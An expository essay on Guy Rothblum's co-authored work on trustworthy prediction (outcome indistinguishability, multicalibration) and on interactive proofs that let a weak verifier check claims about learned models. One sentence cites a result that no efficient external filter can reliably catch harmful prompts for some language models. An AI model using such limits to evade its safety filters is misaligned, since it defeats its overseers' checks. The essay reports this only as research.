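# Guy Rothblum on trustworthy predictions: guarantees defined by what bounded observers can check

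## Rothblum's position and the ideas it rests on

Guy Rothblum is a cryptographer and complexity theorist at Apple. Complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or data a task requires. According to a biography from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Rothblum completed a doctorate at MIT in 2009 under Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of the theory of interactive proofs. Rothblum joined the Weizmann faculty in 2016.

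Much of Rothblum's work since 2018, nearly all of it co-authored, concerns what it takes to trust an algorithm's output. In its strongest form, the position is that nobody can promise that a predicted probability is close to the true one for an event that happens only once, because nobody can observe that true probability. It is possible instead to guarantee that no observer in a specified set, with specified computing power and access to information, could show the prediction to be wrong. Similarly, anyone who makes a claim about a computation or a learned model should be able to prove it to a checker with far fewer resources. Rothblum has argued for the view about predictions under his own name. The view about proving claims comes from joint papers, and combining the two into one position is largely a reconstruction.

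### Probabilities for events that happen once

A predictor is a function that takes an individual's record and returns a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability of some outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a patient being alive in five years. If it returns 0.7 for a patient, it is hard to say what would make 0.7 right, because that patient will either survive or not, and we see the outcome only once. In *Scoring Functions Pt. 2/2*, a lecture at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, Rothblum (2022) began with this puzzle and asked how one could specify the goal of an ideal scoring algorithm without solving it.

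A survival prediction of 0.7 can be read as a frequency when many patients share a type. If patients are sorted by age and tumour shape, it means that 70 percent of patients of this type survive. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), the five-author paper behind most of Rothblum's position on prediction, explains why this reading fails for modern data, where each patient can be the only member of a type and there is no fraction to compute. A predictor may now take in a whole genome or a borrower's browsing history, and even forty yes-or-no measurements allow about a trillion types, more than the number of people who have ever lived.

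Another reply is to suppose that true probabilities exist even if no one can observe them. On this view, Nature, the real but unknown process behind the data, assigns each individual a probability and then draws the outcome from it. This view is coherent, and Rothblum and his co-authors use it throughout, but it doesn't provide a way to check a prediction. A patient's survival is consistent with a true survival probability of 1, 0.7 or 0.01. As Dwork and colleagues point out, the outcomes can't even show whether Nature is random, since every true probability might be 0 or 1.

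Calibration is a partial answer. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed it in the early 1980s as a minimum requirement for forecasters. A predictor is calibrated if, among the individuals with prediction *v*, a fraction of about *v* have the outcome. Anyone with enough records can check this without access to Nature's probabilities. But a predictor can easily be calibrated without using any information about individual patients. If 70 percent of all patients survive, a predictor that returns 0.7 for everybody is calibrated.

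### The half-and-half example

Rothblum gets past this point with an idea from cryptography. Cryptographers call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm that receives a sample from one or the other answers "yes" with nearly the same probability in both cases. "Efficient" usually means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For example, an eavesdropper with unlimited time could tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no" by trying every key. The encryption still counts as secure because no eavesdropper with a realistic amount of time can tell them apart. Security is therefore defined relative to a class of observers, and a stronger observer might break the encryption.

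Rothblum's *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, a survey for the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2023, applies the idea to prediction with an example that Dwork and colleagues had already used in almost the same words. Suppose that half the population has true probability 1 and the other half has true probability 0. If the two halves are easy to tell apart, a predictor can learn to give nearly the right answer for each person. But suppose that no efficient observer can use a person's record to guess their half with noticeably better than 1/2 accuracy. This could happen if, for instance, a cryptographic function with a secret key determined each person's outcome from their record. The best feasible model then predicts 1/2 for everyone. Its prediction is off by 1/2 for every individual, but no efficient observer can refute it from the data.

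No cleverer test could succeed. An observer tests the predictor by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones, which here are just coin flips. Suppose an efficient test accepted 60 percent of records with their real outcomes but only 50 percent of records with coin-flip outcomes. A guesser could then use it to predict a new person's outcome by attaching a coin flip to the record and running the test. If the test accepts, the guesser keeps the coin's value, and otherwise reverses it. A short calculation shows that this guess is right 60 percent of the time. In general, an efficient test with a gap of ε gives an efficient guesser with success rate 1/2 + ε. The example assumed that no efficient guesser beats 1/2 by a noticeable margin, so no efficient test can have a noticeable gap.

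Dwork and colleagues built a general requirement, called outcome indistinguishability, on this comparison between real and simulated outcomes. Rothblum acknowledges in his survey that a predictor can meet the requirement and still be far from Nature's probabilities, as in the example. He describes the result as an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot refute. The guarantee also covers only observers limited to the information in the record. If a new blood test separates the halves, an observer who has the test can immediately refute the prediction of 1/2.

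The cryptographic example shows that a prediction can be impossible for these observers to refute without being at all close to the truth. Diseases don't seem to hide their causes with cryptography, and the example doesn't require them to. How far such predictions are from the truth for real patients is an empirical question, which the example doesn't help answer.

### What average loss leaves out

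The usual way to judge a predictor is by its loss, the average penalty its predictions receive over the population. A loss function assigns each penalty once the outcome is known. Under squared loss, a common choice, if the predictor gives a patient a 0.7 probability of survival and the patient survives, the penalty is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

The standard theoretical guarantee for this approach is agnostic learning. The learning algorithm must produce a predictor whose loss is nearly as low as that of the best model in a fixed benchmark class, such as all linear rules. "Agnostic" means that the guarantee doesn't assume any model in the class is good. If the best linear rule is wrong 30 percent of the time, agnostic learning guarantees only an error rate of about 30 percent.

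Rothblum grants in the Eurocrypt survey that these methods have had enormous success. The complaint is that a loss value leaves basic questions open, beginning with what level of loss counts as good. The half-and-half example makes this concrete. Predict 1/2 for everyone, and the squared loss is 1/4 for each person whatever happens. That figure is the same in three very different worlds:

| How outcomes arise | Loss of predicting 1/2 | Lowest loss an efficient predictor could reach |
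| --- | --- | --- |
| A fair coin decides each person's fate | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Fates are fixed, and no efficient observer can tell the halves apart | 1/4 | about 1/4 |
| Fates are fixed, and a marker in the record shows each person's half | 1/4 | 0 |

The predictor is exactly right in the first world and the best anyone can feasibly do in the second, but in the third a better prediction is feasible. Neither the loss nor overall calibration distinguishes these worlds, because half the population has the outcome in each. A simple test that outputs "yes" whenever the marker agrees with the outcome does identify the third world, because it outputs "yes" for all the real outcomes but only half of the simulated ones.

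Comparison with a benchmark class helps here only if the class contains a model that uses the marker. It also doesn't address Rothblum's next question, which is how a subgroup fares. The survey describes a population made up of a small group S and a large group T, where one linear rule is nearly perfect on S and a different one is nearly perfect on T. If, for example, S is 4 percent of the population and T's rule is wrong for half of S, the overall error rate is about 2 percent. An agnostic learner may return T's rule and fully meet its guarantee, even though members of S get predictions no better than coin flips and the class contained a rule that would have worked well for them. Rothblum cites the *Gender Shades* study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as evidence that standard tools perform badly on protected groups in practice. This concern led Rothblum and his co-authors to multicalibration,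 which requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once.

The remaining complaint is that we can't learn from an average what one individual's prediction means. The alternative seems to me only a partial answer, because a number that is wrong about everyone satisfies it in the half-and-half example. The individual gets an assurance about the whole system of predictions: nobody in the stated class of observers, using that person's record or anyone else's, could find a pattern that the predictor has missed. This is more informative than a loss value, but it doesn't establish a fact about the individual.

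Rothblum still uses loss functions: the second half of the survey covers joint work with Gal Yona that aims for low loss within every group. Reingold, a frequent co-author, also argues in the talk *Learn Now, Optimize Later* that minimizing a loss fixed in advance can miss properties that fairness requires.

### Interactive proofs

The other half of the position rests on an older idea, the interactive proof, which is a protocol in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover may be powerful and dishonest, while the verifier has limited computing power and can flip coins. The protocol must have completeness, meaning that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted, and soundness, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability, called the soundness error.

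A textbook example shows how asking questions can replace a long calculation. The prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Instead of searching through the relabellings, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the scrambled copy carries no information about the verifier's choice, and the prover is right half the time. The probability that a prover making a false claim answers correctly in all of twenty independent rounds is therefore 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

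The honest prover in that protocol may need enormous computing power, so the protocol is a poor model for checking a cloud provider's work. In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Rothblum removed this requirement for a large class of computations. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the running times for a computation laid out as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications with *n* inputs, *S* operations and *L* layers. The prover's time is polynomial in *S*, so proving takes longer than computing but is still feasible. The verifier's time is *n* times a polynomial in *L* and log *S*. For a billion operations, log *S* is about 30, so a verifier can check a wide and shallow computation in much less time than it takes to run it.

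The protocol works backwards from the output, reducing the prover's claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the input, which the verifier holds and can check directly. Each claim concerns a polynomial that encodes the layer's values, and the verifier tests it at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about one layer will probably have to lie about every earlier layer too, and the verifier will catch the lie when it checks the input.

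The scarce resource here is computing time, but it can be data when the claim is about a learned model. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff set up that version of the problem. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes it as a user with few samples questioning a powerful, untrusted learner about whether a model is valid.

### What Rothblum has said and what is reconstruction

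Rothblum states the view about prediction in his own name in the Eurocrypt survey and the UCLA lecture, though in the survey he credits the results to joint work and says he borrows freely from the original papers. He does not discuss interactive proofs in the survey.

The best evidence that Rothblum sees the two lines of work as connected is European Research Council grant 819702, which both the survey and the 2020 paper acknowledge. The original project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's register of funded research, is about proofs that a weak verifier can check, and it mentions neither prediction nor fairness. But by the end of 2024 the final report, *Foundations of Verifiable Computing*, included both proof systems for machine learning and algorithmic fairness among its highlights, and presented the fairness work as a bridge to the cryptographic study of proofs. The project's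 publication list on CORDIS includes the papers on outcome indistinguishability, multi-group learning and interactive proofs for machine learning.

This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the report is unsigned and grant recipients have reason to present their work as unified at the end of a grant. The report also uses "verified" loosely. The fairness algorithms provably meet their definitions, but that is different from having a protocol by which a prover convinces a skeptical verifier. The grant documents are evidence of a shared outlook, but they contain no theorem that joins the two halves.

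The survey, the lecture abstract and the grant reports contain no statement on catastrophic risk from AI. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is Rothblum's nearest joint work on the subject. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably catch harmful prompts.

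## When a prediction counts as good: outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration

Comparing real outcomes with simulated ones becomes a definition once we fix who does the comparing. Draw an individual *i* at random from the population. Nature supplies the real outcome *o*, and a coin weighted by the prediction for *i* supplies a simulated outcome *õ*. A distinguisher, or test, is an algorithm *A* that receives the individual with one of the two outcomes and answers 1 ("accept") or 0. Dwork and colleagues, who besides Cynthia Dwork are Michael Kim, Omer Reingold, Rothblum and Gal Yona, say that a predictor *p* satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a class of tests, with error ε, if every test in the class satisfies

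|Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the test's advantage. A predictor fails if its simulated outcomes make some test accept too often or too rarely, so a test accepting does not mean the predictor is good.

The *p* after the semicolon stands for the test's access to the predictor. The authors picture a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. In no-access OI, the board sees only patients' files and their real or simulated outcomes. In sample-access OI, it also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients. Oracle-access OI lets it query the program about anyone, including patients not in the files, and code-access OI lets it read the program's code. The board doesn't see Nature's probabilities at any level.

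### Tests and groups

No-access OI is nearly the same as multiaccuracy, which requires the average prediction to be correct within every group in a stated collection. For a group S, the relevant test accepts when the person is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage equals the fraction of the population in S times the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome in S. A small advantage therefore means a small gap, but smaller groups need a smaller ε. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires an ε of 0.001.

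Tests can also be translated into groups. Any deterministic test that is given only outcomes defines two groups, the people it would accept with outcome 1 and the people it would accept with outcome 0. If the average prediction is right to within ε/2 in both groups, the test's advantage is at most ε.

A predictor can be correct on average and still treat individuals arbitrarily. Suppose everyone's true probability is 1/2, and a predictor gives each person a 0 or a 1 at random. In any large group that a simple rule picks out, the average prediction is still about 1/2. A test that uses the predictions can detect the problem by accepting when the prediction and the outcome are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time with real outcomes and half the time with simulated ones.

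Multicalibration rules such predictors out by requiring calibration within every group. This is multiaccuracy for a finer collection of groups, each consisting of the people in some S who share a prediction. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced both notions in 2018 as fairness requirements. Dwork and colleagues later proved that sample-access OI and multicalibration can each be used to guarantee the other, though the OI error ε may have to be much smaller than the multicalibration error α. With predictions rounded to *m* values, their proof gets multicalibration error α for groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population from OI with ε = α²γ/m. If α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and m = 10, then ε is 0.0001.

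### Repairing a predictor

Say a lender's model gives all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.6, and 600 of them repay. The model is calibrated, but only 80 of the 200 applicants in a group S repay. The test "in S and repaid" accepts with probability 0.08 on real outcomes and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on outcomes simulated from the model's scores. The test's advantage is the difference, 0.04, so the model fails outcome indistinguishability for any ε below that.

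The test that catches the error also shows how to fix it, by lowering the prediction for S from 0.6 to 0.4, its actual repayment rate. (This treats the observed rates as true averages; with real data they are estimates.) We don't need to know each person's true probability to calculate the improvement. Because the true probabilities in S average 0.4, the change cuts the mean squared distance from them by exactly 0.2² within S. Since S is a fifth of the population, the overall mean squared distance falls by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008.

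After the repair, however, the model is no longer calibrated overall. The other 800 applicants still have a score of 0.6, but 520 of them, or 65 percent, repay. The test "outside S and repaid" therefore accepts with probability 0.52 on real outcomes and 0.48 on simulated ones. Raising these 800 scores to 0.65 fixes both problems and reduces the distance by another 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002.

Even with thousands of overlapping groups, the corrections can't keep undoing each other forever, because each one reduces the predictions' mean squared distance from the true probabilities, which can't fall below zero.

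Dwork and colleagues apply this argument to arbitrary tests. Their algorithm starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone and looks for a test whose advantage exceeds ε. For the people on whom the test's result depends on the outcome, it shifts the predictions by half the advantage, in the direction that brings the two acceptance rates together, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. This shift is much smaller than moving a group to its average. In the loan example, it would lower S only from 0.6 to 0.58. But it works for any test, and each step reduces the distance by at least 3ε²/4. The distance starts at no more than 1/4, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(3ε²) repairs, or 833 for ε = 0.02.

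The algorithm stops when no test has an advantage above ε, so the final predictor satisfies OI. That predictor may still be far from the truth. In the half-and-half example, the algorithm finds nothing to repair, and the distance stays at 1/4.

### What free queries cost

The repair argument works at all four levels of access, but the resulting predictors differ greatly in size. Dwork and colleagues measure size by the number of logic gates in a circuit. In their bounds, *s* is the size of each test, *q* is the number of queries it makes and *d* is the number of bits in a person's record.

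| Level | What a test sees | Predictor size that suffices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-access | outcomes | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample-access | outcomes and the sampled people's predictions | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle-access | outcomes and answers to any query | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code-access | outcomes and the program | d^(2^O(1/ε²)), for tests of polynomial size |

None of these bounds depends on how complicated Nature is. Without free queries, each repair adds two copies of a test to the circuit, so the size grows by a fixed amount each time. A test with free queries calls the current predictor up to *q* times, so each repair builds about 2*q* copies of that predictor into the next one, and the size multiplies each time.

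Some of this growth is unavoidable if a conjecture widely held by computer scientists about cliques is true. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The conjecture is that counting the cliques of size *k* in a network of *n* points takes time *n* to a power proportional to *k*. Dwork and colleagues construct a population in which each record consists of a network and a clique size, and the outcome is one bit computed from the number of cliques of that size.

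A test can check an outcome for size *k* without doing the full count. For each point in the network, it queries the predictor about cliques of size *k* − 1 among that point's neighbours. Adding up the answers counts every clique of size *k* *k* times. The predictor may be wrong about some networks, so the test converts each query into queries about random networks, where the predictor is usually right. The test needs little computation of its own because it uses the predictor's counts of smaller cliques. But a predictor that satisfies OI for the whole series of tests, from small cliques to large ones, must be able to count the large cliques itself.

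Simple tests can therefore force a predictor to be nearly as complex as Nature. This surprised the authors, because in cryptography an object that only has to fool easily computed tests is usually easy to compute too. The result rules out predictors much smaller than d^Ω(1/ε), while the construction gives predictors of size d^O(1/ε²) for tests of polynomial size, so the smallest achievable size is still an open question.

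American courts often use risk scores, and people have long argued about what outside auditors should be allowed to see. The authors conclude that auditors should have at least query access, because for a fixed amount of computing power, an auditor who can query the program can run much stronger tests than one who sees only past predictions (sample access). Another result in the paper shows that this extra power comes from choosing queries after seeing the case in question. If an auditor can query the program only in advance and keeps a short set of notes, then sample-access tests, each with one possible set of notes built in, would together catch everything this auditor catches.

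The theorem supports the lesson in principle, but we can't infer from it how much query access matters in practice. Its population consists of clique-counting problems, and nobody has used this kind of argument to show that querying a real recidivism score would reveal errors that can't be found from its past predictions. The theorem also assumes that the auditor has enough data and time to run the tests. Interactive proofs might help when the auditor doesn't.

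### How many observations it takes

Estimating the tests' advantages with a fresh sample for every repair takes roughly (log N)/ε⁴ observations for *N* tests, so the amount of data stays manageable even for a very large class of tests. For no-access OI, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) showed in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the sample size needed depends on the class's fat-shattering dimension, which measures how flexibly the tests can vary across individuals, rather than on log N. They also proved a matching lower bound.

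The best possible rate for multicalibration was unknown until 2026, when *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proved that an average calibration error of at most ε in every group takes about ε⁻³ observations, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε. Plain calibration takes about ε⁻², since one can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. Multicalibration for a fixed number of groups also takes only about ε⁻², because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells, and one can estimate each cell's average separately. The original 2018 algorithm had a guarantee of ε⁻⁷ observations on the same measure of error. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁷ are 100, 1,000 and 10 million observations. These are worst-case rates, and an ordinary dataset may need fewer observations.

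The algorithm that reached ε⁻³ produced a randomized predictor, which flips coins each time it is used. Two identical applicants could receive different scores, which makes auditing harder and fits poorly with the aim of trustworthy prediction. Fixing the coin flips in advance can destroy calibration. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a type that never repays and half to a type that always does. A predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. It is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the applicants with score 1/3 repay. But if the coin flips are fixed so that each type always gets the same one of these two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

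*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) solves this problem by first estimating a range for each record's average outcome, which is narrow for records that occur often in the data. The algorithm keeps the predictor near this range and then fixes the coins. The number of observations needed for the resulting deterministic predictors grows as ε⁻³, compared with about ε⁻⁶ for earlier ones. The same method gives sample-access OI for *N* tests with about (log N)/ε² observations. Multicalibration needs an extra factor of 1/ε because it amounts to a number of tests that is exponential in 1/ε.

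Randomness does reduce the data needed for a weaker goal. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) studied multiaccuracy combined with calibration over the whole population, which is enough for several uses that previously relied on multicalibration. If the number of groups grows as a power of 1/ε, randomized predictors need about ε^(−5/2) observations and deterministic ones about ε^(−8/3). A regulator who insists that identical people get identical scores would therefore need more data.

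### Good performance for every group

A model with low average loss can predict poorly for a small group even when a good rule for that group exists. In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) used outcome indistinguishability (OI) to prevent this. Their goal is a single predictor whose loss within each group is nearly as low as that of the best benchmark model for that group. If the groups don't overlap, one can train a model for each and combine them. When groups overlap, this goal is impossible for some loss functions, because two groups can require opposite predictions for the people they share.

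The goal is feasible if a fixed rule *f* turns a person's record and true probability into the best prediction for that person, regardless of the rest of the population. For squared loss, *f* returns the true probability. When the loss counts errors, *f* predicts "yes" if the probability is at least 1/2. Rothblum and Yona prove that such a rule is also necessary, provided each individual case has only one best prediction. If the loss can also be estimated from a sample, OI yields a learning algorithm.

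They build one test for each pair of a group *g* and a benchmark model *h*. The test takes a batch of people with their outcomes and predictions, keeps the members of *g*, and compares the loss from applying *f* to the predictions with the loss of *h*. It accepts unless the first loss is noticeably higher. On simulated outcomes it nearly always accepts, because there the predictions are the true probabilities and *f* makes the best use of them. OI implies that it also nearly always accepts on real outcomes, so the predictor must do about as well as *h* on *g*.

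The lender's original model gives everyone in S a score of 0.6, so *f* predicts that they will all repay. Let *h* be the rule that nobody in S repays. On simulated outcomes, *f* is wrong about 40 percent of S and *h* about 60 percent, so the test accepts. On real outcomes, *f* is wrong about 60 percent and *h* about 40 percent, so the test rejects. After the repair lowers the score to 0.4, *f* also predicts that nobody in S will repay, so it does as well as *h*.

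The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and the number of benchmark models. It grows faster than that as the groups get smaller, and groups below a chosen minimum size get no guarantee.

### Objections

The authors grant that a model nobody can refute may still be false, and they considered a stronger requirement, which they call prediction indistinguishability. A test is given the real outcome with either Nature's probability or the predictor's, and must accept about equally often in both cases. One simple test accepts more often the closer the probability is to the outcome. When Nature's probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1, this test forces the predictor's probabilities to be close to Nature's, which is impossible in the half-and-half example. Nobody could run the test, either, because nobody observes Nature's probabilities.

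Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every day, and a test judges the record of forecasts and outcomes. A fair test should pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. In 2003 Sandroni proved that for every such test, someone who knows nothing about how the weather works can forecast in a way that is at least as likely to pass as a forecaster who states the true probabilities is guaranteed to be. Passing the test is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

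Dwork and colleagues reply that a distinguisher is a different kind of test. Sandroni's forecaster only has to pass a test as often as the possible Nature that passes it least often, whereas OI compares the predictor with the actual Nature. For example, a distinguisher might accept more often the closer the repayment rates of two groups are. Some possible Natures would make it accept rarely, so Sandroni's theorem guarantees little, but OI still requires the predictor to reproduce the real gap.

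This answers the objection for OI in general, but less well for sample-access OI, whose tests reduce to calibration within groups. The truth always passes calibration tests, and the repair algorithm succeeds against any Nature. Its success shows that the predictor has captured the patterns these tests can detect, but it isn't evidence that anyone understands why people repay their loans.

Someone also has to choose the tests. Hu and colleagues see this as an advantage and give the example of a self-driving car that must detect obstructions. If parked vehicles appear in fewer than 1 percent of images, a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time may miss every one of them, and there may be too little data to reduce the overall error. Tests that focus on large obstructions use the available data to reduce the errors that matter. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate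 could abuse this choice by deleting the features that define a group, or by choosing benchmark models that are all bad for that group. They say that people should scrutinize these choices separately, but OI itself includes no standard for doing so.

Poor features are a problem even when everyone acts in good faith. A genome identifies almost everybody uniquely but contains little information about whether they will repay a loan. Rothblum adds that features can be informative about the general population and still lack the information that matters for a protected minority. If the lender's records contained nothing about who belongs to S, no test could pick the group out, and a score of 0.6 for everyone would pass.

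The proposed remedy is to collect better features, add tests that use them, and resume repairing the current predictor. Repairing each substantial error brings the predictor closer to the truth, so only a limited number of new features can expose such errors. But someone first has to suspect that a feature is missing, and they can't tell this from a predictor that already satisfies OI on the old records.

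## When a claim about a model can be trusted: interactive proofs and the question of one framework

Testing a predictor takes data, and a person deciding whether to rely on one may have very little. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model with 80 percent accuracy. The buyer can check the 80 percent on a few hundred labelled examples, but it is harder to find out how accurate the best model of the same kind would be. If that model reaches 81 percent, the seller has done well, whereas if it reaches 95 percent, the buyer should refuse.

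Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this problem into a definition. Fix a benchmark class H of models. Let L(h) be the fraction of cases that a model *h* gets wrong, and let L(H) be the lowest such fraction in the class. The seller, acting as prover, claims that

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

The buyer acts as verifier and the seller as prover. They exchange messages, and the buyer ends up with either a model or a rejection. If the seller is honest, the buyer must nearly always get a model that satisfies the inequality. Whatever the seller does, the probability that the buyer accepts a model that violates it must be small.

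A proof that the seller ran the training program correctly wouldn't be enough. Even with a valid proof, the training data may have been skewed, or the program may have got stuck on a poor model.

Estimating L(h) takes about 1/ε² examples, however complicated the class is. If the buyer knew that some model in the class was perfect, this estimate would be enough to judge the seller's model. Learning such a model from scratch would take at least about d/ε examples, where *d* is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of records that its models can label in every possible combination. Usually the buyer doesn't know how good the best model is and must also estimate L(H), which is harder because it depends on all the models the seller didn't offer.

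### Proving that no model does better

Suppose each model in the class has an income cutoff and predicts that people at or above it will repay a loan and people below it won't. The seller proposes a cutoff of $40,000 and reports that 8 percent of applicants earn less than that and repay, while another 8 percent earn at least that and default. The proposed model is therefore wrong about 16 percent of applicants. Any higher cutoff is still wrong about everyone in the first group, and any lower cutoff is still wrong about everyone in the second, so no cutoff has an error rate below 8 percent.

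Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of figures a certificate of loss. The buyer can check both with a small sample and so confirm that the model's error is at most twice the lowest possible. A seller can usually find such a pair because, as the cutoff rises, the first group grows and the second shrinks until they are about equal.

The first main result concerns models that consist of *d* separate cutoffs, such as a lender's cutoffs for *d* different regions. The prover sends *d* pairs of figures. Checking each pair separately would take a number of examples proportional to *d*, but the verifier can treat them all as a single claimed distribution of errors and test whether its own examples fit it. In the simplest case, the prover claims that the errors fall evenly into *d* cells, and the verifier counts how often two examples land in the same cell. These matches are rarest when the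 distribution is even, but even then they start to appear after about √*d* examples, for the same reason that a group of 23 people will probably include two with the same birthday.

Verification therefore takes about √*d* examples, up to logarithmic factors, while learning takes about *d*. For 10,000 cutoffs, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000. The factor of two in the guarantee doesn't explain the saving, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that learning a model with at most twice the lowest error also takes about *d* examples. Estimating the lowest error without a prover takes about *d* examples too.

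The saving can't be much larger than this in general. According to Shafer's slides, Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that a protocol for any class of VC dimension *d* needs at least about √d/ε² examples if it has to work for every distribution. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) matches this rate without the factor of two for models that output 1 on a union of intervals. But its honest prover knows the distribution exactly, which no real seller does.

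### Checking answers with random examples only

The second result is about the kind of data available rather than the amount. A parity is a function that indicates whether an odd number of certain bits in a record are 1. Any function of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities, and it is Fourier-sparse if only a few of the weights, at most *t*, are nonzero. This broad class includes decision trees.

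If the buyer knows which parities matter, they can estimate the weights from random examples. Including an unnecessary parity does no harm, since its estimated weight will be close to zero, but omitting an important one can ruin the model. The standard way to find the important parities, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, compares records that differ in a single bit. Flipping a bit changes a parity only if the parity includes that bit. Random samples of long records almost never contain such pairs, so the algorithm needs queries, in which it chooses a record and receives its label. Under a widely held assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class from random examples alone.

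In the protocol, only the prover can make queries. The verifier runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and sends the algorithm's queries to the prover, but builds those queries around a few records whose labels it already has. It secretly picks one bit position, flips that bit in each of these records, and sends the prover a scrambled description of every combination of the results. The prover has to label every combination *n* times, each time with a different one of the *n* bits flipped. Flipping the secret bit again restores the verifier's own records, so their labels are among the answers, but the prover can't tell where. A prover who lies often will probably contradict one of the known labels, and the algorithm takes majority votes, so a few undetected lies don't spoil the result.

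Both parties' running times grow polynomially in *n*, *t* and 1/ε. But the theorem assumes that every string of bits is equally likely as a record and that each record has one fixed label, and neither is true of real loan applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a simpler protocol for cases where records are easy to get and labels are hard to get. The verifier sends the prover a large batch of unlabelled records, asks for their labels, and checks a random sample of them itself. If 5 percent of the prover's labels are false, 100 random checks will miss all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The number of checks doesn't depend on *d*. This doesn't contradict the √d bound, because here too each record has one fixed label and the verifier can draw as many unlabelled records as it needs.

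### A class where checking is as hard as learning

For the third result, suppose there are about d² possible records, all with true label 1, and a random collection of models, each of which outputs 1 on half the records and 0 on the other half. If all records are equally common, every model is wrong half the time, and an honest prover can get one of them accepted.

Now suppose instead that the data comes only from the half of the records on which one model outputs 1. That model is perfect, and every other model in the class is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A dishonest prover can behave as if all records were equally common. With far fewer than *d* examples, the verifier sees almost no record twice in either case, so it can't tell the two situations apart. Its examples also fit many models in the class, so it can't pick out the perfect one by itself.

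A verifier that must output a model from this class therefore needs about *d* examples, the same number that learning requires, up to a logarithmic factor. Giving the prover more data or more powerful queries doesn't help. The obstacle is again L(H), since the verifier can't rule out a better model than the one the prover offers.

### Claims about a whole distribution

Tal Herman and Rothblum have studied a broader kind of claim, in which a data firm reports a property of an unknown distribution over *N* items, such as how many items ever occur or how evenly the probability is spread. Checking such claims without help can take nearly *N* samples.

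An earlier protocol by Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur works for any property. The prover sends the full list of *N* probabilities. The verifier uses about √*N* samples to test whether the list matches the real distribution, then computes the property from the list. The drawback is that the verifier has to read a message of length about *N*.

Herman and Rothblum's protocols from 2022 and 2023 avoid this for label-invariant properties, which don't depend on which item has which probability. Their *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* later covered any property that a circuit with few layers can decide from the full list, but with a much smaller saving. Their *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2025) recovered the larger saving by assuming that a dishonest prover also has limited computing power. In the table, ρ is the gap between the distance from the property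 at which the verifier must accept and the distance at which it must reject, and *D* is the number of circuit layers. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Properties covered | Verifier's samples | Verifier's reading | Dishonest provers ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any (Chiesa and Gur) | √N/ρ² | about N | all |
| Label-invariant (2022, 2023) | √N, times a power of 1/ρ | √N, times a power of 1/ρ | all |
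| Decidable with *D* layers | D + N^0.99 | D + N^0.99 | all |
| Distance computable in polynomial time (2025) | √N/ρ² | √N/ρ² | efficient ones |

For a million items, √N is 1,000 and N^0.99 is about 870,000, so the third protocol matters mainly as evidence that some saving is possible in principle.

In the 2025 protocol, the prover sends a short commitment to all *N* probabilities instead of the full list. It computes the commitment with a hash function, which turns long inputs into short strings. The verifier can then ask for individual entries and check each one against the commitment. To change an entry later, the prover would need two different inputs with the same hash, and cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find these for a good hash function. The whole exchange takes four messages. This assumption allows shorter messages and less work than in Chiesa and Gur's protocol,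 with about the same number of samples.

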